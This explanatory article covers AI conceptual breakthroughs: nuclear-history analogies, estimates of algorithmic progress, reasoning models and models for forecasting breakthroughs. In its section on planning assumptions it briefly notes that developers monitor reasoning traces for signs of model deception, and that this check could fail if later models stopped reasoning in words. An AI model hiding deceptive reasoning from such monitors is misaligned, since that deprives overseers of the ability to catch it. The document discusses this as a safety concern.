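# Conceptual breakthroughs in AI: how they are forecast and how they change plans

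## What is a conceptual breakthrough, and why do plans depend on it?

A conceptual breakthrough in artificial intelligence (AI) is a new idea about how to build or train AI systems that leads to advances that more computing power alone would not have produced, or would have produced only much later. The usual example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A more recent one is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Forecasters care about such ideas because past trends may not hold after one arrives. Governments and AI companies care because their rules and safety programmes depend on assumptions about how people will build AI in the years ahead.

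Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates the difficulty with a story from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in the next morning's newspaper and thought of the neutron chain reaction while walking in London. If a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, each of those could split another atom, and the reaction would sustain itself. Russell used the story in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) to argue against confident claims that human-level AI was centuries away. In a 2021 lecture reported by The Herald, he said that atomic energy had gone from impossible to "essentially solved"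 in less than 24 hours, and that it is foolhardy to bet against human ingenuity when the future is at stake.

The breakthrough took longer than the story suggests. Szilard had not found an element that could sustain a chain reaction, and his 1934 patent application relied on carbon, beryllium and a particle made of two neutrons that no experiment had shown to exist. The German chemist Otto Hahn did not discover fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, until December 1938. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the first working chain reaction to 2 December 1942, nine years after Szilard's walk. Rutherford was talking about striking atoms with protons from an accelerator, and he was right that this is a hopeless way to generate power. He knew how much energy the nucleus held and, according to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, feared that people might release it before they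 had learned to live in peace.

The anecdote suggests that when an expert calls something impossible based on known methods, the judgement covers little beyond those methods. Neither the judgement nor the anecdote shows how often an unknown method turns up. People retell the story because Szilard was right, while similar attempts by physicists to answer a dismissal are forgotten if they fail. Estimating the rate would require a list of ideas compiled by someone who did not yet know which would work.

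Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that in the years before fission was discovered, only two people, Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, thought of a neutron chain reaction. Once news of fission became public in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each arrived at the idea independently within about a week. Fission was the missing fact that made the idea nearly unavoidable. The date of a breakthrough like this is hard to forecast, but it depends heavily on what else is already known.

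### What goes into an AI system

AI progress has three main inputs. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Data is what the model learns from, which is mostly text for language models. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into a working system. Scaling means improving a model by adding compute, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) without changing the method. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which let a model reach the same performance with less compute.

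Training a language model takes two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct piece more likely. This repeats trillions of times. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts a task, a human rater or an automatic check scores the attempt, and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more common.

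The transformer changed the first stage. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 as a method for machine translation. Earlier language networks processed a sentence one word at a time, while a transformer relates all the words in a passage to each other at once. This suits chips that do many calculations in parallel, so developers could train a single model on far more text, with far more compute.

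Reasoning models changed the second stage. In 2024 OpenAI trained o1 from an existing language model, GPT-4o, using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The new model writes out a long chain of working before it replies. Performance on mathematics, science and programming rose sharply, and rose further when the model had more time to work, so using more compute to answer a question became a second way to improve results.

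Russell (2022) argued in *If We Succeed* that general-purpose AI still needed conceptual breakthroughs, and that these made up most of the remaining work. Language systems already processed thousands of times more text than any person has read, yet their understanding was brittle and "often parrot-like", so more data or compute seemed unlikely to be enough. Russell called such breakthroughs "inherently unpredictable". He quoted John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, who said in 1977 that the job required "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and would take between five and 500 years.

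Russell's description of language models was out of date within about two years. The improvement came partly from scaling, which he had doubted, and partly from the reasoning model, which is the kind of new idea he had said the field needed. Both sides of the argument can therefore cite the episode as evidence. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, gives a different argument for the importance of algorithms. He estimates that a person's brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by the age of 30. Leading training runs had passed that figure around two years before he wrote, and on most tasks developers could match the amount of data a person learns from. He reasoned that if AI still fell short of people, the cause was the learning algorithm. The argument depends on a rough estimate of the brain's compute, but it explains why someone who takes scaling seriously might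 still expect large surprises from new methods.

### Three sizes of advance

People use the word "breakthrough" for different things. The largest is a new paradigm, a change in the methods that most leading AI work shares. In the early 2010s, for example, the field moved from systems built around hand-designed rules and features to deep neural networks, which learn their own from data. A change like this can make a sensible-looking forecast wrong, because the forecaster was extrapolating from the old methods.

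Erdil gives several examples of people underestimating what AI would be able to do. In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over, assuming that a programmer must first be able to write down the rules for a task. Deep learning removed that requirement. Economists then began describing AI as a cheap source of predictions, which fitted the systems of 2012 to 2019 but not the text and image generators that followed. A table of AI's abilities that the researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016 contains no question answering, programming, mathematics or image generation. Erdil picked these examples to make a point, and forecasters have also made the opposite error. Russell recalls that the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1957 that machines would handle the full range of human problems "in a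 visible future".

A large improvement within a paradigm keeps the shared methods and makes them work much better. Where a paradigm ends is partly a matter of choice. The transformer is a large improvement within deep learning, but it started a new paradigm if large language models count as their own. Erdil calls the move to reasoning models a "paradigm shift", although o1 started as an ordinary pretrained transformer and reinforcement learning was decades old. The label matters little to planners, who need to know whether a new method changes costs, abilities or how the system works internally. Reasoning models changed all three to some degree.

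Progress also comes from many small improvements, such as cleaner training data, better-tuned settings and faster code. Their effects multiply, so twenty-four improvements of 10 percent each give a factor of 1.1<sup>24</sup>, or about 9.8, which is nearly the same as one idea worth a factor of ten. The total alone doesn't show which of the two happened, and researchers are still measuring how much past progress came from a few large ideas. The difference matters a great deal for planning because small gains arrive one at a time, from many people, and form a trend that anyone can extend, while a single large gain arrives all at once in one laboratory, which may keep it secret. A conceptual breakthrough can produce a new paradigm or a large improvement within an old one, but a series of small improvements doesn't count as a breakthrough, however large their combined effect.

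### Why the label comes late

Researchers seldom recognize a breakthrough at first. Nuclear fission is an extreme case, because leading physicists misread the decisive result for four years. Ord describes how Fermi's team split uranium atoms in 1934 but believed they had made new, heavier elements, a supposed discovery that helped Fermi win the Nobel Prize in 1938. Ida Noddack, a German chemist, suggested the correct explanation in 1934, but she offered no proof and her paper had little influence.

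In AI, the delay usually occurs because an idea needs other things before it becomes useful. The central ideas behind deep learning go back to the 1970s and 1980s, but they only proved useful once there was enough data and computing power. The transformer's inventors had evidence that it translated well, but the evidence that it could support a general-purpose system came later, as others trained much larger versions on much more text.

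Ideas that look like breakthroughs but lead to little are also easy to forget. In *Human Compatible*, Russell recounts how expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, brought AI a commercial revival in the mid-1980s before the bubble burst. In 2022 Russell thought it likely that the coming decade would see a swing away from pure deep learning and back to modular systems founded on logic and probability, a view he admitted was "far from universally shared". So far the leading laboratories have gone the other way. Anyone who counts past breakthroughs is working from a list that leaves out ideas that once looked promising but failed, and a planner who waits until experts agree that something is a breakthrough will have waited too long.

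### The assumptions that plans rest on

In the preface to *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that nobody can predict exactly how or when AI will develop, but that people must plan anyway. Any such plan depends on strategic assumptions, which are beliefs about how AI will develop that must be true for the plan to work. Planners can find them by supposing that a belief is false and checking whether the plan would still work. Four such assumptions recur in AI policy and safety work, and a conceptual breakthrough could invalidate any of them.

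One is that controlling compute is the main way to control AI. Advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make, so a government can count them and restrict their sale, which is much harder to do with ideas. Export controls on chips depend on this, as do compute thresholds, which are rules that apply to a model once its training has used more than a set amount of compute. Ord's history contains a rough precedent. By the end of the Second World War, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but low-grade ore was too plentiful for that control to last. Wartime engineers also gave up on enriching uranium with centrifuges, but small teams later got them working with fairly minor changes, at about 50 times the efficiency of the other approaches. Better algorithms could likewise weaken a limit on compute. The usual reply is that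 a better method makes every chip more valuable, so whoever owns the most chips gains the most from it. Both effects are real. The first matters more for keeping a particular dangerous ability out of reach, because the compute needed for it keeps falling, while the second may matter more for staying ahead of a rival.

Many plans also assume that warning will come in time. A company may promise to add safeguards when its tests show a dangerous ability, or a government may delay a law until the harm is clearer. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), argues that when to start preparing depends on how long preparation takes as well as on when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start preparing. A warning can also be wasted, as the nuclear case shows. In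 early 1939 the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about chain reactions, and Fermi called them a "remote possibility". When pressed for a number, Fermi said 10 percent, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. Rabi did not consider that remote. By the end of April Germany had a secret nuclear project. The American programme got presidential support that year but then, by Ord's account, languished in a badly run committee for much of the war.

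Plans also assume that few actors lead. Agreements between laboratories, inspections and treaties are easier when they need to cover only a few parties, and at present the cost of training the best models keeps that number small. The atomic bomb provides evidence both for and against this assumption. The idea of the chain reaction spread within weeks, despite Szilard's efforts to keep it secret, and all five major powers attempted a bomb. Only the United States finished one during the war, which took a programme that employed a thousandth of the population at its peak. Whether an AI breakthrough lets more developers catch up with the leaders will depend on how much compute the new method needs and how long its inventors can keep it secret.

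The last of the four is that today's safety methods will work on future systems. Some of these methods depend on particular features of current models. For example, developers check a reasoning model's written reasoning for signs of deception, which they couldn't do if a later model reasoned in some form other than words. Russell tries to avoid this kind of dependence with an argument that doesn't rely on transformers or any other design. He thinks nearly all AI, from chess programs to reinforcement learning, pursues a fixed objective that people have specified, probably badly, and that the remedy is a machine that remains uncertain about what people want. Engineers would still have to work out how to build that uncertainty into whatever systems the field is training.

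These assumptions can fail together. Suppose a new method let a developer match the best existing models at a hundredth of the cost. Limits on compute would restrict developers less, more of them could build models as capable as the best ones, and everyone would have less time to prepare. The new systems might also differ so much from earlier ones that existing safety tests measured the wrong things. A single discovery could therefore weaken chip controls, oversight of a few large laboratories and testing before release all at once, so a plan that relies on these three protections may be less secure than it appears.

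## How much of past progress came from a few large ideas?

Researchers usually use compute as a common unit for comparing advances as different as a new network design and a cleaner set of training data. If an old method needs 300 units of compute to reach some level of performance and a new method needs 100, the new one has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. In principle, gains multiply, so a researcher can estimate the total for a decade and how many ideas contributed to it. Early estimates suggested that gains accumulated fairly smoothly. Newer experiments suggest that most of the gain in language models came from two ideas that became more valuable as training runs grew, although that result relies on small models and a long extrapolation.

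### The early estimates

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, compared later image-recognition networks with AlexNet, whose success in 2012 drew wide interest to deep learning. They trained the networks on the same collection of photographs and counted how many operations each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a halving every 16 months. Five designs had held the record in turn, at 4.3, 11, 21, 25 and 44 times AlexNet's efficiency, so no single step improved efficiency by more than a factor of 4.3.

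The figure depends partly on how the networks were trained. A smoother schedule for one training setting often raised a network's measured efficiency two- to fourfold, and the total would have been 30 if AlexNet's training had stopped once it was very close to its final accuracy. A more serious problem for anyone interested in breakthroughs is that the count starts with AlexNet and gives AlexNet itself no credit. Any measure of this kind leaves out the idea that first made a task possible. Hernandez and Brown thought that new abilities probably made up more of the progress than later savings did. They guessed that DQN, a 2013 game-playing system, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute to reach the level of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, by scaling alone.

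For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used statistics instead of retraining. They gathered test results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a known formula for how a model's loss depends on its size and its training text:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts unseen text. N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. The researchers then assume that the effective values of N and D grow by a fixed percentage each year, so a 2020 model should beat a 2015 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text. The yearly growth that best fits the data is the rate of algorithmic progress.

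Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The conference version of their paper gives a wider interval, 2 to 22 months at 90 percent confidence. At the central rate, algorithmic progress would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023. They called this a naive extrapolation and did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so they attributed more of the improvement to scaling than to algorithms.

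Ho and colleagues put the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 46. That equals nearly two years of ordinary progress, or about a fifth of the total improvement on a logarithmic scale. On this reading the transformer was a large idea, but most of the improvement came from other sources. The smoothness of the estimated progress was partly an assumption, because the formula made progress depend on the date and gave the transformer almost the same advantage at every size. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents changed over time, and these fitted nearly as well. There was too little historical data to tell whether progress came from a steady stream of inventions or from a few whose value grew.

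### Taking a transformer apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They began with ablation on a tiny transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component with an older one, retrained the model, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

Most components gave small gains. A newer activation function, the formula each unit of the network applies to its input, gave a gain of 1.17. A better way of marking word order gave 1.44. Moving the step that rescales signals inside the network gave 1.87, and a modern optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, gave 1.67. Different schedules for the size of those adjustments made almost no difference.

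The combined gain was also smaller than the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" by reversing four post-2017 changes at once. Multiplying the separate results implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates what each part contributes. The same problem affects any tally of small improvements. For example, twenty-four gains of 10 percent multiply to about a factor of ten only if none of them overlap.

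Even the whole step from the main pre-transformer design to a modern transformer accounted for a factor of only 7.9 at this scale. The researchers had not tested better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, or mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network runs for each piece of text. Adding published estimates for these three brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

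### A gain that grows with the run

Gundlach and colleagues propose an explanation in which a compute-equivalent gain can vary with the amount of compute used. They define the gain as a function, f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new method reaches the same performance with C/f(C). This function is constant for a scale-invariant improvement but rises with C for a scale-dependent one, so a test on a small model will understate what a scale-dependent innovation is worth on a large model.

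To find out which kind the transformer was, they trained two families of models at many sizes. One consisted of transformers. The other consisted of LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the word-by-word networks that were standard before 2017. The largest models had between 20 and 30 million parameters. The researchers subtracted 1.9 from each loss, because text is never fully predictable and no model can remove that part. What remained fell along a regular curve as compute increased:

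LSTM: 39.7 × C<sup>−0.067</sup>

2017-style transformer: 74.9 × C<sup>−0.089</sup>

The transformer's loss falls faster with compute because its exponent is larger. By the second formula, a transformer trained with 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, a very small run, has a remaining loss of 2.82. By the first formula, an LSTM would need about 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP to match it, or 14 times as much. At 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, close to the amount of compute that the paper uses for notable models in 2023, the transformer's remaining loss is 0.83, and an LSTM would need about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or 1,300 times as much. The same architecture's advantage slightly more than doubles with every tenfold increase in its training compute.

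At 2017 compute levels, the paper's estimated gain is 77-fold. This is close to the 61-fold gain Hernandez and Brown had found in translation from a 2014 network to the original transformer, which provides some independent support for the lower part of the curve.

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide training compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that put most of any extra compute into model size. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that size and text should grow about equally. At the modest scales where Kaplan's team had worked, the two rules need nearly the same compute to reach a given performance. The gap grows with scale, and at 2023 levels the older rule needed 3.7 times as much compute.

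Most later refinements, by contrast, had little effect on the slope. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.089 for the 2017-style one, so their curves are almost parallel. The choice of optimizer also made little difference.

For 2023 budgets, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers sized by Kaplan's rule, a 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla correction and a 2.6-fold gain from all the scale-invariant changes combined. The total gain is about 3,360-fold. Because the factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is to count doublings. The total is 11.7 doublings, of which the transformer supplied 8.5, Chinchilla 1.9 and the scale-invariant changes 1.4. The two scale-dependent ideas therefore account for 88 percent of the gain the researchers could reconstruct, and the transformer alone for 72 percent.

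### How firm the 88 percent is

The reconstruction accounts for much of the earlier estimate, but its total of 3,360 is still smaller than the estimated 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. The true gap may be larger, because Gundlach and colleagues apply the 22,000 to the period from 2012 to 2023, whereas Ho and colleagues calculated it from 2014. Better data could explain some of the gap, but Fogelson, one of Gundlach's coauthors, has said that their paper doesn't claim it must.

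The extrapolation is the weakest part, because the experiments stop several orders of magnitude below the compute budgets at which the gains become large. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 estimate, discussed an earlier version of the paper in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He accepted that scale dependence probably explains a large share of measured progress, but described the researchers as "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. In their own sensitivity test, the researchers held the measured loss fixed at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP and changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two large ideas accounted for most of it throughout, so their share is less sensitive to the exponents than the total is.

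The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to train large transformers well, and nobody has made a similar effort for LSTMs. With better settings, an LSTM might scale better than the ones tested. The list of small improvements is also incomplete, because it ends in 2023 and can't include methods that companies have kept secret.

Another correction would strengthen the case for large ideas. The 2.6 for everything else includes a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which Gundlach and colleagues treated as constant across scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points to later work in which this gain also rises with compute. One study estimates a 7-fold gain at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and another a 20-fold gain at only 10<sup>20</sup>. The estimates differ widely, but either would make mixture-of-experts a third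 scale-dependent idea. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly finds that the most important innovations in DeepSeek-V3, an efficient Chinese model that uses this design, work best at scale.

Scale dependence also makes the "rate of algorithmic progress" hard to interpret. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines that the field adopts the transformer in 2018, invents nothing more, and keeps training larger transformers until 2025. If the advantage over LSTMs grows tenfold as the runs grow, the statistical method used by Ho and colleagues would show tenfold algorithmic progress after 2018, although the algorithm never changed. Gundlach and colleagues find that the efficiency of a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM. If mixture-of-experts gives a constant twofold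 gain over an ordinary transformer, the same series doesn't improve at all relative to the ordinary transformer.

One commenter on Byrnes's essay partly defended the older method. The data include models of similar size from different years, so in principle the statistics can separate better algorithms from more compute. The commenter added that compute and time are so closely correlated that the results are very noisy.

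The eight-month halving time may therefore depend on growth in compute. If training budgets stopped growing, measured algorithmic progress could slow sharply even if researchers were as inventive as before. Scale-dependent ideas are also hard to spot early, since they may look modest in small-scale tests. They give an advantage to developers with large budgets.

### Small ideas in the NanoGPT contest

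The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides a much more detailed record of progress at one small scale. Entrants train a language model of about 124 million parameters, the size of OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model from 2019, to a fixed loss on a fixed body of text. They all use eight chips of the same type, and the fastest time wins. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

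A METR researcher, with help from an AI coding tool, sorted the records by how original each idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting a setting, produced about a 21-fold gain out of the total 31-fold, or nearly nine-tenths on a logarithmic scale. This is almost the reverse of the pattern in the LSTM experiments. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen changes, each of which saved between half a second and four seconds. The clearest breakthrough was Muon, an optimizer that a contestant invented for the third record and that developers later used in the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

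The contest was almost bound to produce this result, because it began with a transformer already in place and its rules fix the model's size. An idea that helps only in large runs could not win. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, found no clearly strong dependence on scale among the records. The list of records also omits every idea that failed. It does show how far patient tuning can go within a fixed design. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes AI agents that made about 10,000 training runs on a related track and cut training steps from 2,990 to 2,930, a 2 percent improvement.

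The contest's 31-fold gain in under two years is faster than any of the historical estimates, partly because many early entries applied techniques that the field already knew. Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets about 1.6-fold a year, close to what the LSTM and transformer experiments imply at similar compute. The match is worse for 2019 to 2023, where the experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain and the contest implies 6.77-fold. Gundlach suspects that some contest tricks work only at the contest's scale, and also that the experiments missed some real innovations.

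### What better data contributed

Both the contest and the LSTM experiments hold the training text fixed. Beren argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that this leaves out the main source of improvement, better data, which forecasters count as "algorithmic" progress because they tend to give that label to any improvement compute doesn't explain.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared the gains from better training data and better model designs. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model design and a public collection of training text. They then trained models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 design with 2025 text. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from pages that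 Reddit users had linked to. The later collections drew on far more of the web, and their makers used trained classifiers to select the text most likely to improve a model.

The two studies measure different things, which may be why this result seems to contradict the finding that two ideas about architecture and training budgets produced most of the gain. Patel and Han begin in 2019, when the transformer was already standard, so they leave out its introduction, the largest source of gain in the other study. They score models on ten sets of fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions rather than by loss, because loss on one body of text isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different text. Gundlach and colleagues measure loss and keep the text constant, so their estimate can't include gains from data. Patel and Han report observed results at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, while Gundlach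 and colleagues' 88 percent figure is an extrapolation to budgets about a thousand times larger.

Given these differences, the results are reasonably consistent. After the transformer arrived, changes to the model saved a modest amount of compute at small scale, and better text saved more. Patel and Han doubt that the ratio would hold for the largest models, because a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also argue that model research was valuable mainly because it made huge runs possible, by keeping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, a benefit that a measure of compute saved doesn't include.

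### Where Byrnes thinks the progress came from

Byrnes combines much of this evidence into a single account. He credits the transformer with a huge gain, and all other changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 with perhaps a tenfold gain, or about 30 percent a year. His account also includes four other kinds of progress: methods that let a model handle long texts, engineering that makes better use of particular chips, better data, and changes such as reasoning that are hard to express as efficiency gains.

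He checks the account against nanochat, a small model that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built. It matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from the learning algorithm, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from data. The split is a guess, and many others would also multiply to 600. In it, data contributes more than the learning algorithm by a ratio of 1.6 to 1. In Patel and Han's later measurements, data also contributed more, but the ratio was about 3 to 1.

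Byrnes's account conflicts with a claim by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei wrote in 2025 that leading companies regularly find improvements worth about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold, and guessed that the total was around 4-fold a year. Byrnes thinks some of this is double counting. If a company buys more chips, the chips may spend more time waiting for one another, and engineers then have to recover the lost efficiency. Counting both the new chips and the recovered efficiency as progress counts the same gain twice. But Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models, and Amodei can see results that outsiders can't. Another commenter listed many techniques in recent Chinese models that the ablation experiments never tested. Byrnes's factor of ten is best treated as an informed guess about published methods.

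### The jump from reasoning models

Reasoning models fit awkwardly into all these accounts, because the new training comes after pretraining and the benefit appears in what a model can do. The change can still be expressed in the usual unit, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though each answer also takes more compute. However, a single factor like this describes only a one-time shift.

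Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in the trend on four measures: an index that combines many benchmarks, an index of mathematics tests, METR's estimate of the length of task that a model can complete half the time, and a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier scores on each measure and checked how well each curve predicted later ones. On three of the four measures, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the scores best overall. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. A forecaster who had extended the older line would have underestimated the first reasoning models, and underestimated each new generation by more.

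The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. Developers began to use more compute for answers, more reinforcement learning and long written reasoning within the same few months, so the data can't separate their effects. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, though there was only about a year of earlier data to detect a break. WeirdML gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't targeted. The three measures that did accelerate depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

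Estimates that include this later stage of training are much higher than the older ones. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated about threefold a year. The higher estimates depend on trend lines fitted to a handful of models, and Epoch AI notes that the same approach has occasionally produced absurd rates, as high as 30,000-fold a year. Anson Ho's best guess, with all stages of training included, is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50.

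## How do forecasting models put a date on the next breakthrough?

Even a well-measured rate of past improvement doesn't give a date for the next large idea. Forecasters have tried to find one in three ways. Some treat breakthroughs as random events that arrive at a steady average rate. Others count the insights that researchers have already found and guess how many are missing. The best-known forecasts estimate how much compute advanced AI would need and when someone could afford it, and include new ideas only as a yearly reduction in the compute needed. Most of these forecasters were trying to date artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person, rather than the next breakthrough. But each model's dates depend heavily on its assumption about how new ideas arrive.

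### A steady rate

The simplest model has one unknown, the hazard rate r. This is the chance per year that a breakthrough happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. To find the chance of a breakthrough within t years, divide the period into many short slices. The chance that nothing happens in a single slice is slightly below one, and the product over all the slices is exp(−rt). The chance of at least one breakthrough is the remainder:

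P = 1 − exp(−rt)

In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave about a 6 percent chance to Anthropic's forecast that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by early 2027. He thought meeting that date would probably take an algorithmic breakthrough, and that breakthroughs large enough to break the trend come "more like every 10 years than every couple of years", at least for the automation of software engineering. One per decade means r = 0.1 per year, so the chance of at least one within five years is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39 percent.

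The rate may change as the field grows. If research effort rises fivefold and the rate rises in proportion, r becomes 0.5 and the five-year chance is 92 percent. But researchers duplicate one another's work and tend to find the easier ideas first. If the rate instead rises with effort to the power 0.3, it is multiplied by only 5<sup>0.3</sup>, or about 1.6, and the chance is about 56 percent.

| Assumption | Rate per year | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years |
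|---|---|---|---|
| One breakthrough per decade | 0.10 | 39% | 63% |
| Five times the effort, exponent 0.3 | 0.16 | 56% | 80% |
| Five times the effort, rate in proportion | 0.50 | 92% | 99% |

The exponent is only an illustration, but it shows how much depends on the returns to extra research, and therefore on whether AI systems are now adding to it. Greenblatt even gives a reason to expect the rate to fall. In a larger field, more contributions make up the overall trend, so a single idea has to be bigger to stand out. He adds that this argument weakens if a few ideas are worth vastly more than the rest, because averaging doesn't smooth out differences that large.

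The figure of one breakthrough per decade is also uncertain. Greenblatt mentions it in passing, without listing any events. If it rested on a single event in ten years, a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from one breakthrough in 400 years to slightly more than one every two years, and the five-year chance could be anything from 1 to 94 percent. The rate also depends on which events count and when the count starts. Someone who includes deep learning's success in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024 has three events in 14 years, which gives a five-year chance of 66 percent. Starting just after the 2012 success leaves two events and lowers the chance to 51 percent.

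The formula's result also doesn't depend on how long the field has already waited. After 20 years without a breakthrough, the chance of one in the next five years is still 39 percent, because the forecaster treats r as known. In practice, a long wait is a reason to suspect that r is lower than the forecaster assumed.

### Learning the rate from failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, treats the rate as unknown and lowers his estimate of it as failures accumulate. His report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person hears how much effort the field has put in and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what this person should have believed in 2021 about when AGI would arrive.

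One forecasting model starts with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes that before the first trial every possible value of that chance is equally likely. After n failures in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). After 64 years without artificial general intelligence (AGI), the chance for the next year is therefore 1/66, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20 percent.

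Davidson thinks this is far too high. Under the same rule, the founders of the field should have given themselves a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. The answer also changes with the arbitrary choice of a year as the unit. If each month counts as a trial, the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99 percent. Davidson therefore uses a more general rule for the chance of success in the next trial:

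E(p) = 1/(N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance of success that the forecaster would have given the first trial, and n is the number of failures so far. The number of "virtual successes", v, sets how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example with a starting chance of 1/100. After 100 failures, the estimate falls to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson mostly sets v to 1.

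His central value for N is 300. After 64 failed years, the estimate is 1/364. The chance of failing in each of the next 16 years is 363/364, then 364/365, and so on up to 378/379. Most terms cancel when these fractions are multiplied, leaving 363/379. The chance of success by 2036 is therefore 16/379, or 4.2 percent.

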